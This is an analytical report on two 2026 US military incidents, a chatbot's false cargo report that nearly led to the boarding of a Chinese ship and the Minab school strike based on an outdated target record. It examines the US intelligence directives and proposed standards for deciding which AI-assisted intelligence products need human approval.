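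The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected evidence that had not been there. A reviewer who fills in a checking record at the end of a shift could make the same mistake in good faith, which is another reason to keep automatic logs of the files reviewers open.

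## Two wartime cases from 2026: a false cargo report and a school strike

Two incidents from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran involved working analysts and real operations. In spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report an analyst had made with a chatbot. On February 28, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, on a site that a US target database still listed as military. The US government has published no full account of either incident, so the public evidence is mostly news reports, many based on unnamed sources.

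### A chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the ship incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells their findings in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

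Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They called off the operation after discovering that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The ship continued on its way, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

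This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name. Two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Only one said the cargo report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war." Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the manifest information originated, responded to CNN. Later articles, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's account and so don't confirm it independently.

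CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The chatbot reportedly accessed intercepts in government databases, so it was probably not an ordinary public website, but it could have been a commercial model running on a classified network. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

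Nobody has publicly explained why the chatbot was wrong. The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination. If so, a reviewer who checked the claim against the sources would have found nothing to support it. The chatbot may instead have misread a real entry. Many parts used in nuclear programs also have ordinary industrial uses, so a manifest might list a pump or a type of steel that could serve either purpose. A reviewer would then have found the entry and needed some knowledge of nuclear engineering to see that it proved very little.

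### Where a check could have stopped the report

A person was involved at every stage. The analyst chose the question, accepted the answer, had the report formatted and sent it out, and other people decided to act on it. The report was therefore AI-assisted, and NGA's "machine-generated" label would not have applied to it. A rule requiring only human involvement would not have stopped the report.

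| Stage | A check that could have worked | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst did not detect the error |
| AI formats the report | The analyst records a source for each claim and states that AI identified the cargo | The report looked like any other |
| The report goes out | A second person compares the cargo claim with the manifest | Not publicly known |
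| Commanders receive it | They ask what evidence supports the cargo claim | They treated it as accurate and began preparations |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The analyst had supplied the information about the manifest, and so was in the best position to catch the mistake with little effort. Automation bias, a deadline or a lack of expertise might explain why the analyst didn't catch it. The published accounts don't include how long the analyst spent on the answer.

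Readers take an official layout as a sign that a report has been through the usual process, so formatting can mislead them even though it adds no new claim about the ship. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An analyst writing unaided would at least have had to decide what to cite for the cargo. An agency could restore that step with software that withholds the official template until the analyst has linked each main claim to a source.

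CNN's account leaves unclear whether a supervisor approved the report. For anyone designing an approval process, this is the most important gap, because the remedy depends on it. If nobody reviewed the report, the command needed a reviewer, but if somebody approved it without opening the manifest, a second signature would probably have added little.

The last check worked, and a defender of light review could argue that officials should look hardest at reports that are about to have serious consequences. The Maritime Executive similarly calls the outcome "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time. But boarding a Chinese ship was an unusually conspicuous act, and officials had time to reconsider before anyone went aboard. A false report might not get a second look if it led a unit to fire at a truck within minutes, or if it only added a sentence to someone else's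 assessment.

Urgency doesn't seem to justify skipping the earlier checks. A cargo ship traveling at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in an hour, which aircraft could easily make up. An hour spent checking the manifest would have mattered only if the ship was about to reach port or hand over its cargo.

CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but the published accounts give no number or examples. One near miss can't show how often AI-assisted reports are wrong. This error came to light because somebody caught it, and any count of similar errors would leave out the undetected ones.

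The conditions that made this case possible existed in more than one office. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations used different AI systems and safety procedures and had no single standard for verifying AI output, although general tradecraft standards for sourcing already existed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for putting leading models "directly in the hands" of the department's three million civilian and military personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post. An office that reviews only its official AI program's output would miss reports that any of those people made with a chatbot.

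### The school in Minab and an old target record

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Accounts of the number killed differ. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. These figures could be partly compatible, since The Decoder's counts only children. But the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, in *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), describes all 168 of the dead as pupils. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war, which is consistent with even the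 lower figures.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

An American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. That tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability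 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. If Amnesty's dates are also right, the wall would already have been visible in it. A newer image would have helped, but comparing the old one with an even earlier image might also have revealed the evidence. Albergotti similarly argues that without such a comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

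In July 2026, further reports suggested that commanders had some warning. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its own framing needs caution. Dnevni avaz also reported that commanders knowingly ignored the warnings and approved the strikes, and that the Pentagon and US Central Command had declined to comment because an investigation was under way.

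These reports don't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles Times. Commanders could have known that a record was old without knowing that an analyst had spotted a specific change at the site. A warning about age would still have been a reason to have the site checked again. The warning would have been less useful if most targets carried it, and The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The number of Iranian targets with such warnings is not public.

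### What AI may have contributed to the strike

People suspected AI because the military had used it heavily that day. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports instead that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled the military to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It also reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them.

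None of this establishes that AI selected the school. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti they blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target," meaning one chosen in advance, probably from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. The military was mostly using AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

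His sources give good reasons to think that people created the original error, and the later Los Angeles Times report supports them. It is harder to know whether AI would have caught it. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern a different task, since the reviewers in the Minab case needed to learn that a known building had a new use. Software that searched Iranian websites might have done that well, but only if somebody had set it up to.

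AI could also have contributed without making the original mistake, by letting commanders strike faster than people could recheck old records. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages at least one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because many worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets within 48 hours would take about 21 people working at any one time, or roughly 63 on eight-hour shifts. This seems achievable for a planned campaign, so lack of time alone would not excuse a failure to recheck.

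The military has a process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it used target vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

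Staffing may also have mattered. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from 10 people to one. The published accounts don't establish that the other nine would have checked this record.

### A false claim and an outdated one

The chatbot's claim about the ship was apparently false from the start, while the record of the Minab site appears to have been correct until the building's use changed. A reviewer who traced each claim to its source could have caught the first error, provided they understood the manifest. Tracing the second error might have confirmed it, because the source would have been an old assessment that the site was military. To catch that error, somebody had to ask whether the assessment was still true.

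An approval process that checks only whether the evidence supports the claim will therefore miss records that are out of date. A reviewer also needs to know the date of the evidence and whether the subject could have changed since, as the use of a building can in seven years.

Suppose a list of 10,000 sites is entirely correct at first, and each year 1 percent of the sites that have not yet changed do so. After seven years without updates, about 680 records, or nearly 7 percent, would be wrong, even though nobody had made a mistake when writing them.

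AI could help find outdated target records. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. If such software flagged 80 percent of the 680 outdated records and 5 percent of the correct ones, analysts would have about 1,000 sites to examine instead of 10,000. It would still miss about 136 outdated records.

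The two cases also suggest that neither human nor machine authorship makes a report safe. In the ship case, a person passed on a machine's mistake. At Minab, a fast, partly automated campaign relied on an incorrect record that people maintained. A rule requiring human approval only for AI-written products would have covered the cargo report but not the Minab record.

### Investigations and the senators' letter

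On March 12, within two weeks of the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the AI system Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. The military began an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved, but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a renewed demand for the findings on July 13.

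Three days after CNN's report about the ship, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations of both incidents. They were the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense spending subcommittee. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wrote to Hegseth and to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access, to look for other serious, undisclosed failures, and to make more of their findings public.

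The senators described Minab as a case of an AI targeting platform "relying on outdated geospatial data." Their description is compatible with human error in the underlying record, but no published finding has established that the platform used that record. The letter cited public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm either incident.

They also accused the Pentagon of putting speed ahead of governance and criticized the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on AI. They wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors," which no review process can guarantee. The senators' demand for access is more practical, because inspectors general could obtain the chatbot's logs, the real manifest and any record of who approved the cargo report. They could also find out whether anybody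 vetted the Minab target.

Neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have answered the letter publicly, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released its Minab findings. A broader review was already under way. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reported in June that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID would examine the war as a whole.

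In October, the GAO published findings on the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, the month the war began.

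## What official rules require before a report is shared

The main public directives for American intelligence agencies set standards for what reports contain and hold officials responsible for meeting them, but none requires a person to approve every report before it goes out. In October 2024 the White House added a rule that agencies must warn readers about reports based only on AI. President Trump rescinded that rule in June 2026, and it isn't clear what has replaced it.

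The usual review chain of analyst, colleague, supervisor and releasing official seems to come mostly from agencies' own procedures. An agency that drops part of the chain may therefore depart from its usual practice without breaking any published rule.

### Standards for analysis, whoever writes it

The senators who asked for investigations of the cargo report and the Minab strike trusted tradecraft standards, which have existed for years. A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of "finished intelligence products," as ODNI's *Objectivity* explains. These products had to be timely, objective and properly reasoned, but the passage ODNI quotes from the law doesn't define "finished."

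Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires every analytic product to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. Each product must also follow nine tradecraft standards, which cover matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and alternative explanations.

Nothing in ICD 203 limits it to reports written by people, but much of its wording assumes a human analyst. Software could meet the requirements about a report's text, but other requirements are about what the analyst thinks or intends.

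| What ICD 203 requires | Can a machine-generated product comply? |
|---|---|
| Identify sources and describe their quality | Yes, if the software keeps an accurate record of what it used |
| Express likelihood in standard words | Yes, if testers have measured how often the software is right |
| Say whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports | Yes, if the software can read the earlier reports |
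| Assess plausible alternative explanations | Partly, since a model can list alternatives without seriously testing them |
| State the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment | Not as written, because there is no analyst |
| Be aware of one's own assumptions and reasoning | Not as written |
| Give the reader the message the analyst intended to send | Not as written |

ICD 203 ties each likelihood term to a range, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A detection with a score of 0.87 could become "very likely a missile launcher" if testers had shown that such scores were reliable. But in the earlier made-up search, only one alert in twelve, or about 8 percent, was real, so a launcher at any one of those locations was "very unlikely" on ICD 203's scale. Software that wrote "missile launcher detected" for each alert would badly violate the standard,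 even though it found 90 percent of the launchers.

Confidence is harder to automate. ODNI separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment, and doesn't let analysts state both in the same sentence. An analyst might think an attack is likely but have low confidence because the only source is new. A language model can also write "low confidence", but the reader learns very little from the phrase unless someone has tested what it means when that model uses it.

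The head of each agency must ensure that its products meet the standards, but the directive does not specify how. Agencies must run programs that evaluate products, and ODNI reviews products across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. None of this has to happen before a reader receives the report. If an office sent 1,000 machine-generated reports a day and evaluators examined 100 a month, they would see about one in 300. They might notice that the software overuses "likely," but would probably miss a single report with a badly wrong aircraft count.

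ICD 203 also relies on analysts to raise concerns about bias or political pressure, which they can take to an official in their own agency and then to an independent ombuds at ODNI. The allegations of slanted reporting at US Central Command came to light because people complained. If a manager gave software slanted instructions, the software probably wouldn't report them, so someone else would have to notice.

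### What the sourcing rules cover

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers citations. Its basic requirement is a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote should point to the most original source and give details such as who produced it and when.

Software can write endnotes faster than any analyst, but a language model can cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support. The chatbot in the ship case could have cited the cargo manifest correctly and still been wrong about the cargo. ODNI wants a source's relevance to be apparent to anyone who consults it, but somebody would have to open the manifest to discover the mismatch.

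Analysts must also describe a source whose information is much older or newer than its publication date. ICD 203 lists the age and "continued currency" of information among the factors that affect a source's quality. These rules address the kind of error behind the Minab strike, although they may not have applied to the target record.

ICD 206 applies only to product lines that agencies have designated, and only to assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A count that software makes directly from a satellite image doesn't clearly fit that description. NGA could designate such products anyway, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

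The directive comes closest to mentioning approval in its glossary, which defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated" and sent to outside readers. The definition doesn't require review or specify that a person must do it. An agency could argue that it validates every report when it accredits the model. On another reading, an unreviewed report falls outside the definition, so an agency could avoid the sourcing rules by skipping review. ODNI presumably intended neither result, since it wrote the definition when people produced the reports.

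In a crisis, agencies may also send a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the missing details within 30 days. ODNI therefore already accepts that some work can be done after a product is shared. But the exception covers citations, and 30 days would be far too long to leave an alert about a missile launcher unchecked.

In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that the standard also covers generative AI tools. An analyst who cites a chatbot at least warns readers where a claim came from. It would be better to find and cite the document the chatbot used, since the most original source is preferred under ICD 206.

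### The 2024 rule on reports based solely on AI

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited the military and the intelligence agencies from using AI to make and send out reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless they gave readers enough warning to recognize that the material had no other basis.

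This required only a warning. It did not ban AI-only reports or require anyone to review them, so an agency could send one that no person had read, as long as readers could tell. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label seems designed for this situation, but outsiders can't judge whether its wording is sufficient because it is unpublished.

The framework required human involvement in other uses of AI on the same list. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without oversight from trained staff responsible for the estimates, and they could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. For intelligence reports, the framework required a label instead of human involvement.

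The framework's second list covered uses of AI presumed to be "high impact," including AI as "a sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis." Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following 12 minimum practices for such uses. They had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. Where practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system.

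One of the 12 practices was to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI. A cautious agency might have read this as a reason to have an analyst check each report, but another could have put an official in charge of the system, given that official a way to raise problems, and checked no individual reports. The framework also required "periodic human reviews," but these concerned the system and its risks.

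Agencies could waive any of the 12 practices for up to a year at a time, and could renew the waiver. The chief AI officer first had to determine in writing that a practice would increase certain risks, gravely damage national security or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer could not delegate the decision, and officials had to publish the number of waivers each year. The waivers applied only to the minimum practices, so an agency could not use one to drop the warning.

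The word "solely" left a large gap in the rule. In the earlier example of an office that sends out 100 reports, the warning would have covered the 10 that software produced alone but none of the 60 that analysts wrote with AI help, unless a report was based entirely on that help. An analyst could exempt a report from the rule by adding a fact from another source, without checking anything the AI had written.

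The cargo report is a difficult case. A person was involved throughout, but the report may still have been "based solely on AI outputs" if the claim about the cargo came entirely from the chatbot. The framework covered the Pentagon and was apparently still in force at the time. If the report carried no warning, as the published accounts suggest, it may have broken the rule. A lawyer for the analyst could argue that the analyst supplied the manifest information, or that the framework prohibited only uses with that "intent or purpose."

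### A broader notice with more exceptions

On January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), a directive for the intelligence agencies. Its duty to inform readers extends to data that AI has "produced or substantially influenced," and a watermark is one way to meet it. The duty would cover at least some of the 60 AI-assisted reports. An analyst who accepted a chatbot's main conclusion would have to tell readers, while one who used it to fix punctuation presumably would not.

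The exceptions are broad. Agencies need not tell recipients if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. An agency might reasonably hide that it can identify a particular aircraft automatically, because an adversary who learned this could change the aircraft's appearance. But an agency could use the same reason to hide how little checking a report had received.

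ICD 505 makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis they derive from AI. They must also be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings "when appropriate." Reviewers need that power, but the directive doesn't require them to use it on any particular report or guarantee them the time, so a supervisor who approves 40 reports an hour could comply.

Other parts of the directive would help after something went wrong. ODNI requires agencies to audit their AI, register their models and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from input to output. Good traceability records could help an investigator find out whether a false claim came from the model or from its source, which is still not known in the ship case. AI must also let staff follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 where relevant.

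The agencies must also follow the Intelligence Community's ethics principles, which call for "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment," particularly in cases that might deprive people of constitutional rights. That emphasis is reasonable for surveillance but offers little guidance on a report about a factory abroad.

Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The directive would therefore not require a notice to readers if an analyst put unclassified material into a free chatbot and copied its answer into a report. The cargo chatbot reportedly had access to intercepts, so this exemption probably did not cover it. But Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 agencies, so whether these directives governed its report would depend on how the Pentagon applies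 them to its commands.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). NSPM-11 rescinds the old memorandum "and associated guidance." This almost certainly includes its companion, the 2024 framework, and so removes the framework's ban on AI-only reports without warnings.

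NSPM-11's public text requires testing of AI systems and training on the limits of AI. It also says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and civil liberties. It has no clause on approving or labeling intelligence reports, so an agency could meet these requirements and still send out machine-generated reports with no label.

The replacement rules were due within 90 days, by September 3. The White House told the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to consult the relevant intelligence agencies and then write a policy on governing AI. It also ordered a classified annex by the same date. It is unclear from public sources whether officials have issued either document. If the annex sets out which reports need human approval, the public may never learn what it requires.

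The choice of committee suggests that the policy may concentrate on computer systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes the committee's structure as part of the arrangements for cybersecurity. The committee's members would know how to control access to a model on a classified network, but they may have less to contribute on whether someone should open the image before an aircraft count goes to a commander. The White House also wanted the new policy to match the rules for other federal agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules were not written for intelligence reports.

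It is unclear whether ICD 505 is still in force. It could count as "associated guidance," because ODNI wrote it partly to carry out the Biden memorandum and told agencies to adopt the framework's restrictions. But the directive also rests on separate legal authorities, including a statute, which is a reason to think it still applies. ODNI's undated list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 505 but may be out of date.

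If the directive remains in force, agencies must still tell recipients about AI's part in what they receive, subject to the exceptions. If it fell with the framework, no public directive discussed here would specifically require an AI warning. The best remaining basis for one would then be ICD 203, which requires reports to properly describe their sources and methods. An analyst could argue that a reader can't judge a method without knowing that software applied it. ICD 203 doesn't depend on the Biden memorandum, so it should not have been affected.

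### Congress, the Pentagon and the Maven evaluation

The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023 requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on AI and review them every year. It also requires a chief AI officer for the intelligence community to set testing standards according to risk. Because these requirements are in a statute, a president can't repeal them with a memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* is an unofficial copy of the text with a summary.

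The law also covers a possible feature of the ship case, the use of a commercial model on a classified network. The director's policies must apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models in classified environments, according to the text on Congress.wiki. These provisions govern the software and leave the director to decide how agencies approve the reports it helps write.

Congress also included nearly two dozen AI provisions in the annual defense act for fiscal 2026, by the count in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others direct the Pentagon to develop standards. One creates a steering committee of senior officials to shape the Pentagon's AI policy. The committee's work could lead to a standard for checking AI-assisted intelligence, but creating the committee doesn't commit it to writing one.

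The Pentagon has been moving toward wider use of AI. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aimed to give three million people access to leading models, which makes rules for AI-assisted products more important than rules for fully automatic ones. If 1 percent of those people used a chatbot for one intelligence report a month, they would produce 30,000 a month.

The best evidence about NGA's practice may be in a classified joint evaluation of how the agency had integrated Maven, which inspectors general completed on February 10, 2026. The evaluation's title appears in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Defense Department, which is now also called the Department of War (DoW).

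That follow-up, announced on June 29, will check the status of open recommendations from the Maven evaluation and four others. One of those four, also classified, examined how intelligence agencies use software for human language. The announcement gives no findings. It suggests that officials had not yet closed some recommendations from the Maven evaluation, but those could concern anything from staffing to accuracy. Investigators with access to both reports could tell whether NGA had evidence that its checks worked.

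### Published rules in allied countries

Britain's intelligence assessment staff have common analytic standards much like ICD 203, including a scale of probability words. The two scales differ slightly. "Likely" means 55 to 75 percent on the British scale and 55 to 80 percent on the American one, so software that writes reports for both countries would need to use the right scale for each.

Allied rules on AI are more general. The principles NATO adopted in 2021 and those the British defense ministry published in 2022 call for human responsibility and reliable systems. They apply to whole systems and don't specify who must read an intelligence report before it is shared. Most of the British participants in Hughes and colleagues' study favored a simple note about AI use, similar to the notice in ICD 505.

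The United States and many allies, including Britain, have also endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI that Washington announced in November 2023. Its supporters agree, among other things, to train people who use or approve military AI to make automation bias less likely. The 2024 framework told American forces to follow the declaration, but that instruction presumably ended with the rest of the framework. Allied agencies may have stricter internal rules that they don't publish.

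These differences could matter when countries share reports. An ally that requires an analyst to check every aircraft count might receive an American count that nobody checked. If ICD 505 no longer applies and the sender doesn't voluntarily label the count, the ally's analysts might assume it had passed a review like their own.

### The dispute over procedure

The administration argues mainly that slow adoption is itself dangerous. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are using AI with little regard for human oversight. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that Ratcliffe, the CIA director, has said the United States cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists.

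Timeliness is one of ICD 203's five standards, and the 2024 framework created a lot of work. An agency that wanted software to send finished analysis automatically had to complete the 12 practices or justify a waiver. It also had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses.

But much of that work is done once per system, not once per report. If the assessments and tests took 2,000 hours for software that produces 1,000 reports a day, they would average about 20 seconds per report over a year, compared with six minutes for the careful human review in the earlier example. Delay is a stronger objection, since much of the work has to be done before the software produces its first report. That objection doesn't apply to the warning requirement, which software can meet by adding a sentence.

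Supporters of the memorandum can also point to its safeguards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz find both strengths and gaps and suggest further work for Congress. Horowitz also co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) even interprets NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as a move toward a "more cautious, custodial stance."

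The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that shares its initials with the ethnographers' organization mentioned earlier, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster.

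Klare and EPIC can both be partly right, because NSPM-11 orders more testing and also withdraws specific prohibitions. The critics have the stronger case on the warning rule for intelligence reports. The White House removed that rule immediately and gave officials three months to write a replacement, without requiring the replacement to include a warning. It could have left the old rule in place until the new policy was ready.

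The critics' case is weaker if they assume the old rule made reports safe. The Minab strike and, apparently, the ship incident happened while the framework was in force. The framework did not require anyone to compare the cargo claim with the manifest, and it had no rule about old, manually maintained target records. Restoring it would bring back a useful warning label on AI-only reports, but false reports with that label would still reach readers.

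## Proposed standards for deciding which products need approval

Published rules don't specify which products a person must approve, so agencies have to choose for themselves. Officials and researchers have suggested several ways to decide, often in only a sentence or two of a speech. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for intelligence reports.

### Approving every product

The simplest standard requires a person to approve every report before it goes out. No agency head appears to have proposed this publicly, but the senators who demanded reports free of AI errors would presumably want a standard at least this strict. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict which reports will matter. The cargo report would have needed approval even if everyone at the command had thought it routine.

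Volume is the main difficulty. Bredenkamp told Congress that the amount of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Suppose the number of products triples too, so that the office with 17 reviewers goes from 1,000 products a day to 3,000. The reviewers would have two minutes for each product instead of six. If their catch rate fell in proportion, from 60 to 20 percent, they would still catch 18 errors a day, but the office would send out 72 wrong products a day instead of 12.

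A defender could answer that an office that can check 1,000 products a day should send only 1,000. That is reasonable for long assessments, which busy readers may not finish. For aircraft counts, the office would hold back 2,000 products a day, about 1,940 of them correct, to stop 60 wrong ones.

### Approval by subject

Whitworth said that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation might need a human to double-check, an idea he called "AI humility," according to Breaking Defense. He suggested this as a principle and did not announce a policy.

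He had told the Defense Writers Group in 2024 that these three fields matter so much because analysts in each have to tell similar things apart. In targeting, they have to distinguish a combatant from a civilian. In warning, they have to know what is normal at a site before they can recognize a troubling change. In navigation, they look for new hazards, such as an obstacle near a runway or an undersea mountain missing from the charts. He said a wrong identification could lead to "some sort of apology on behalf of our nation."

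A rule based on subject is easy to apply, because an office usually knows a report's subject before it is written. A manager could route every targeting report to a reviewer and let software send crop surveys without review.

But the three fields cover a lot of routine work. NGA told Congress that commercial satellite imagery helps it validate more than 70 million features in its maritime products. Checking each feature for one minute would take about 1.2 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 800 people reviewing six hours a day. Most are probably uncontroversial, like a pier that has stood in the same place for decades.

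The rule could also miss dangerous reports. A report on a ship's cargo isn't obviously about targeting, warning or navigation until somebody proposes boarding the ship. An agency could add weapons proliferation to the list, but the next harmful report might be about something else.

Reviewers may also have the least time in targeting. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting might produce results faster than people can authenticate them, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning applies mainly to moving targets, since people can recheck a fixed site before a campaign begins. A rule based on subject therefore works best as a first sort, with different procedures within each subject. For example, a report of a new obstacle beside a runway might need approval, while a report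 of an unchanged pier would not.

### Approval by consequence

Bredenkamp's promise to keep people in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" implies a different test, in which an office would ask what a reader might do with a report and how bad the result would be if the report were wrong. The office would then treat a flood map for a rescue team differently from one used to choose a bombing route.

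Bredenkamp also said AI should handle "the volume, the speed, the pattern recognition" while people ask what the results mean, according to Breaking Defense. Counting fighters on an airfield is pattern recognition, but software that counts a fuel truck as a fighter can lead a commander to bomb the truck. If an office had people only interpret results, it might have nobody checking the counts they rely on.

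Andreas Ehstand, who proposed a record of checks for military purchasing, also offers a more detailed version of approval by consequence. In his Divergent Options article, an office keeps its usual procedure for most documents but has an independent reviewer compare the riskiest passages with their sources. In contracts, those passages are the conditions, exceptions, approval authorities and delivery obligations. The reviewer checks them in all of the most valuable contracts and in a sample of the others. Ehstand presents this as an option and doesn't recommend it over the record of checks.

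An intelligence agency could make a similar list, which might include a target's identity and location, the date of the evidence, and any claim that something is absent. A reviewer with six minutes could then spend them on the two or three sentences that might get someone killed instead of the background paragraphs.

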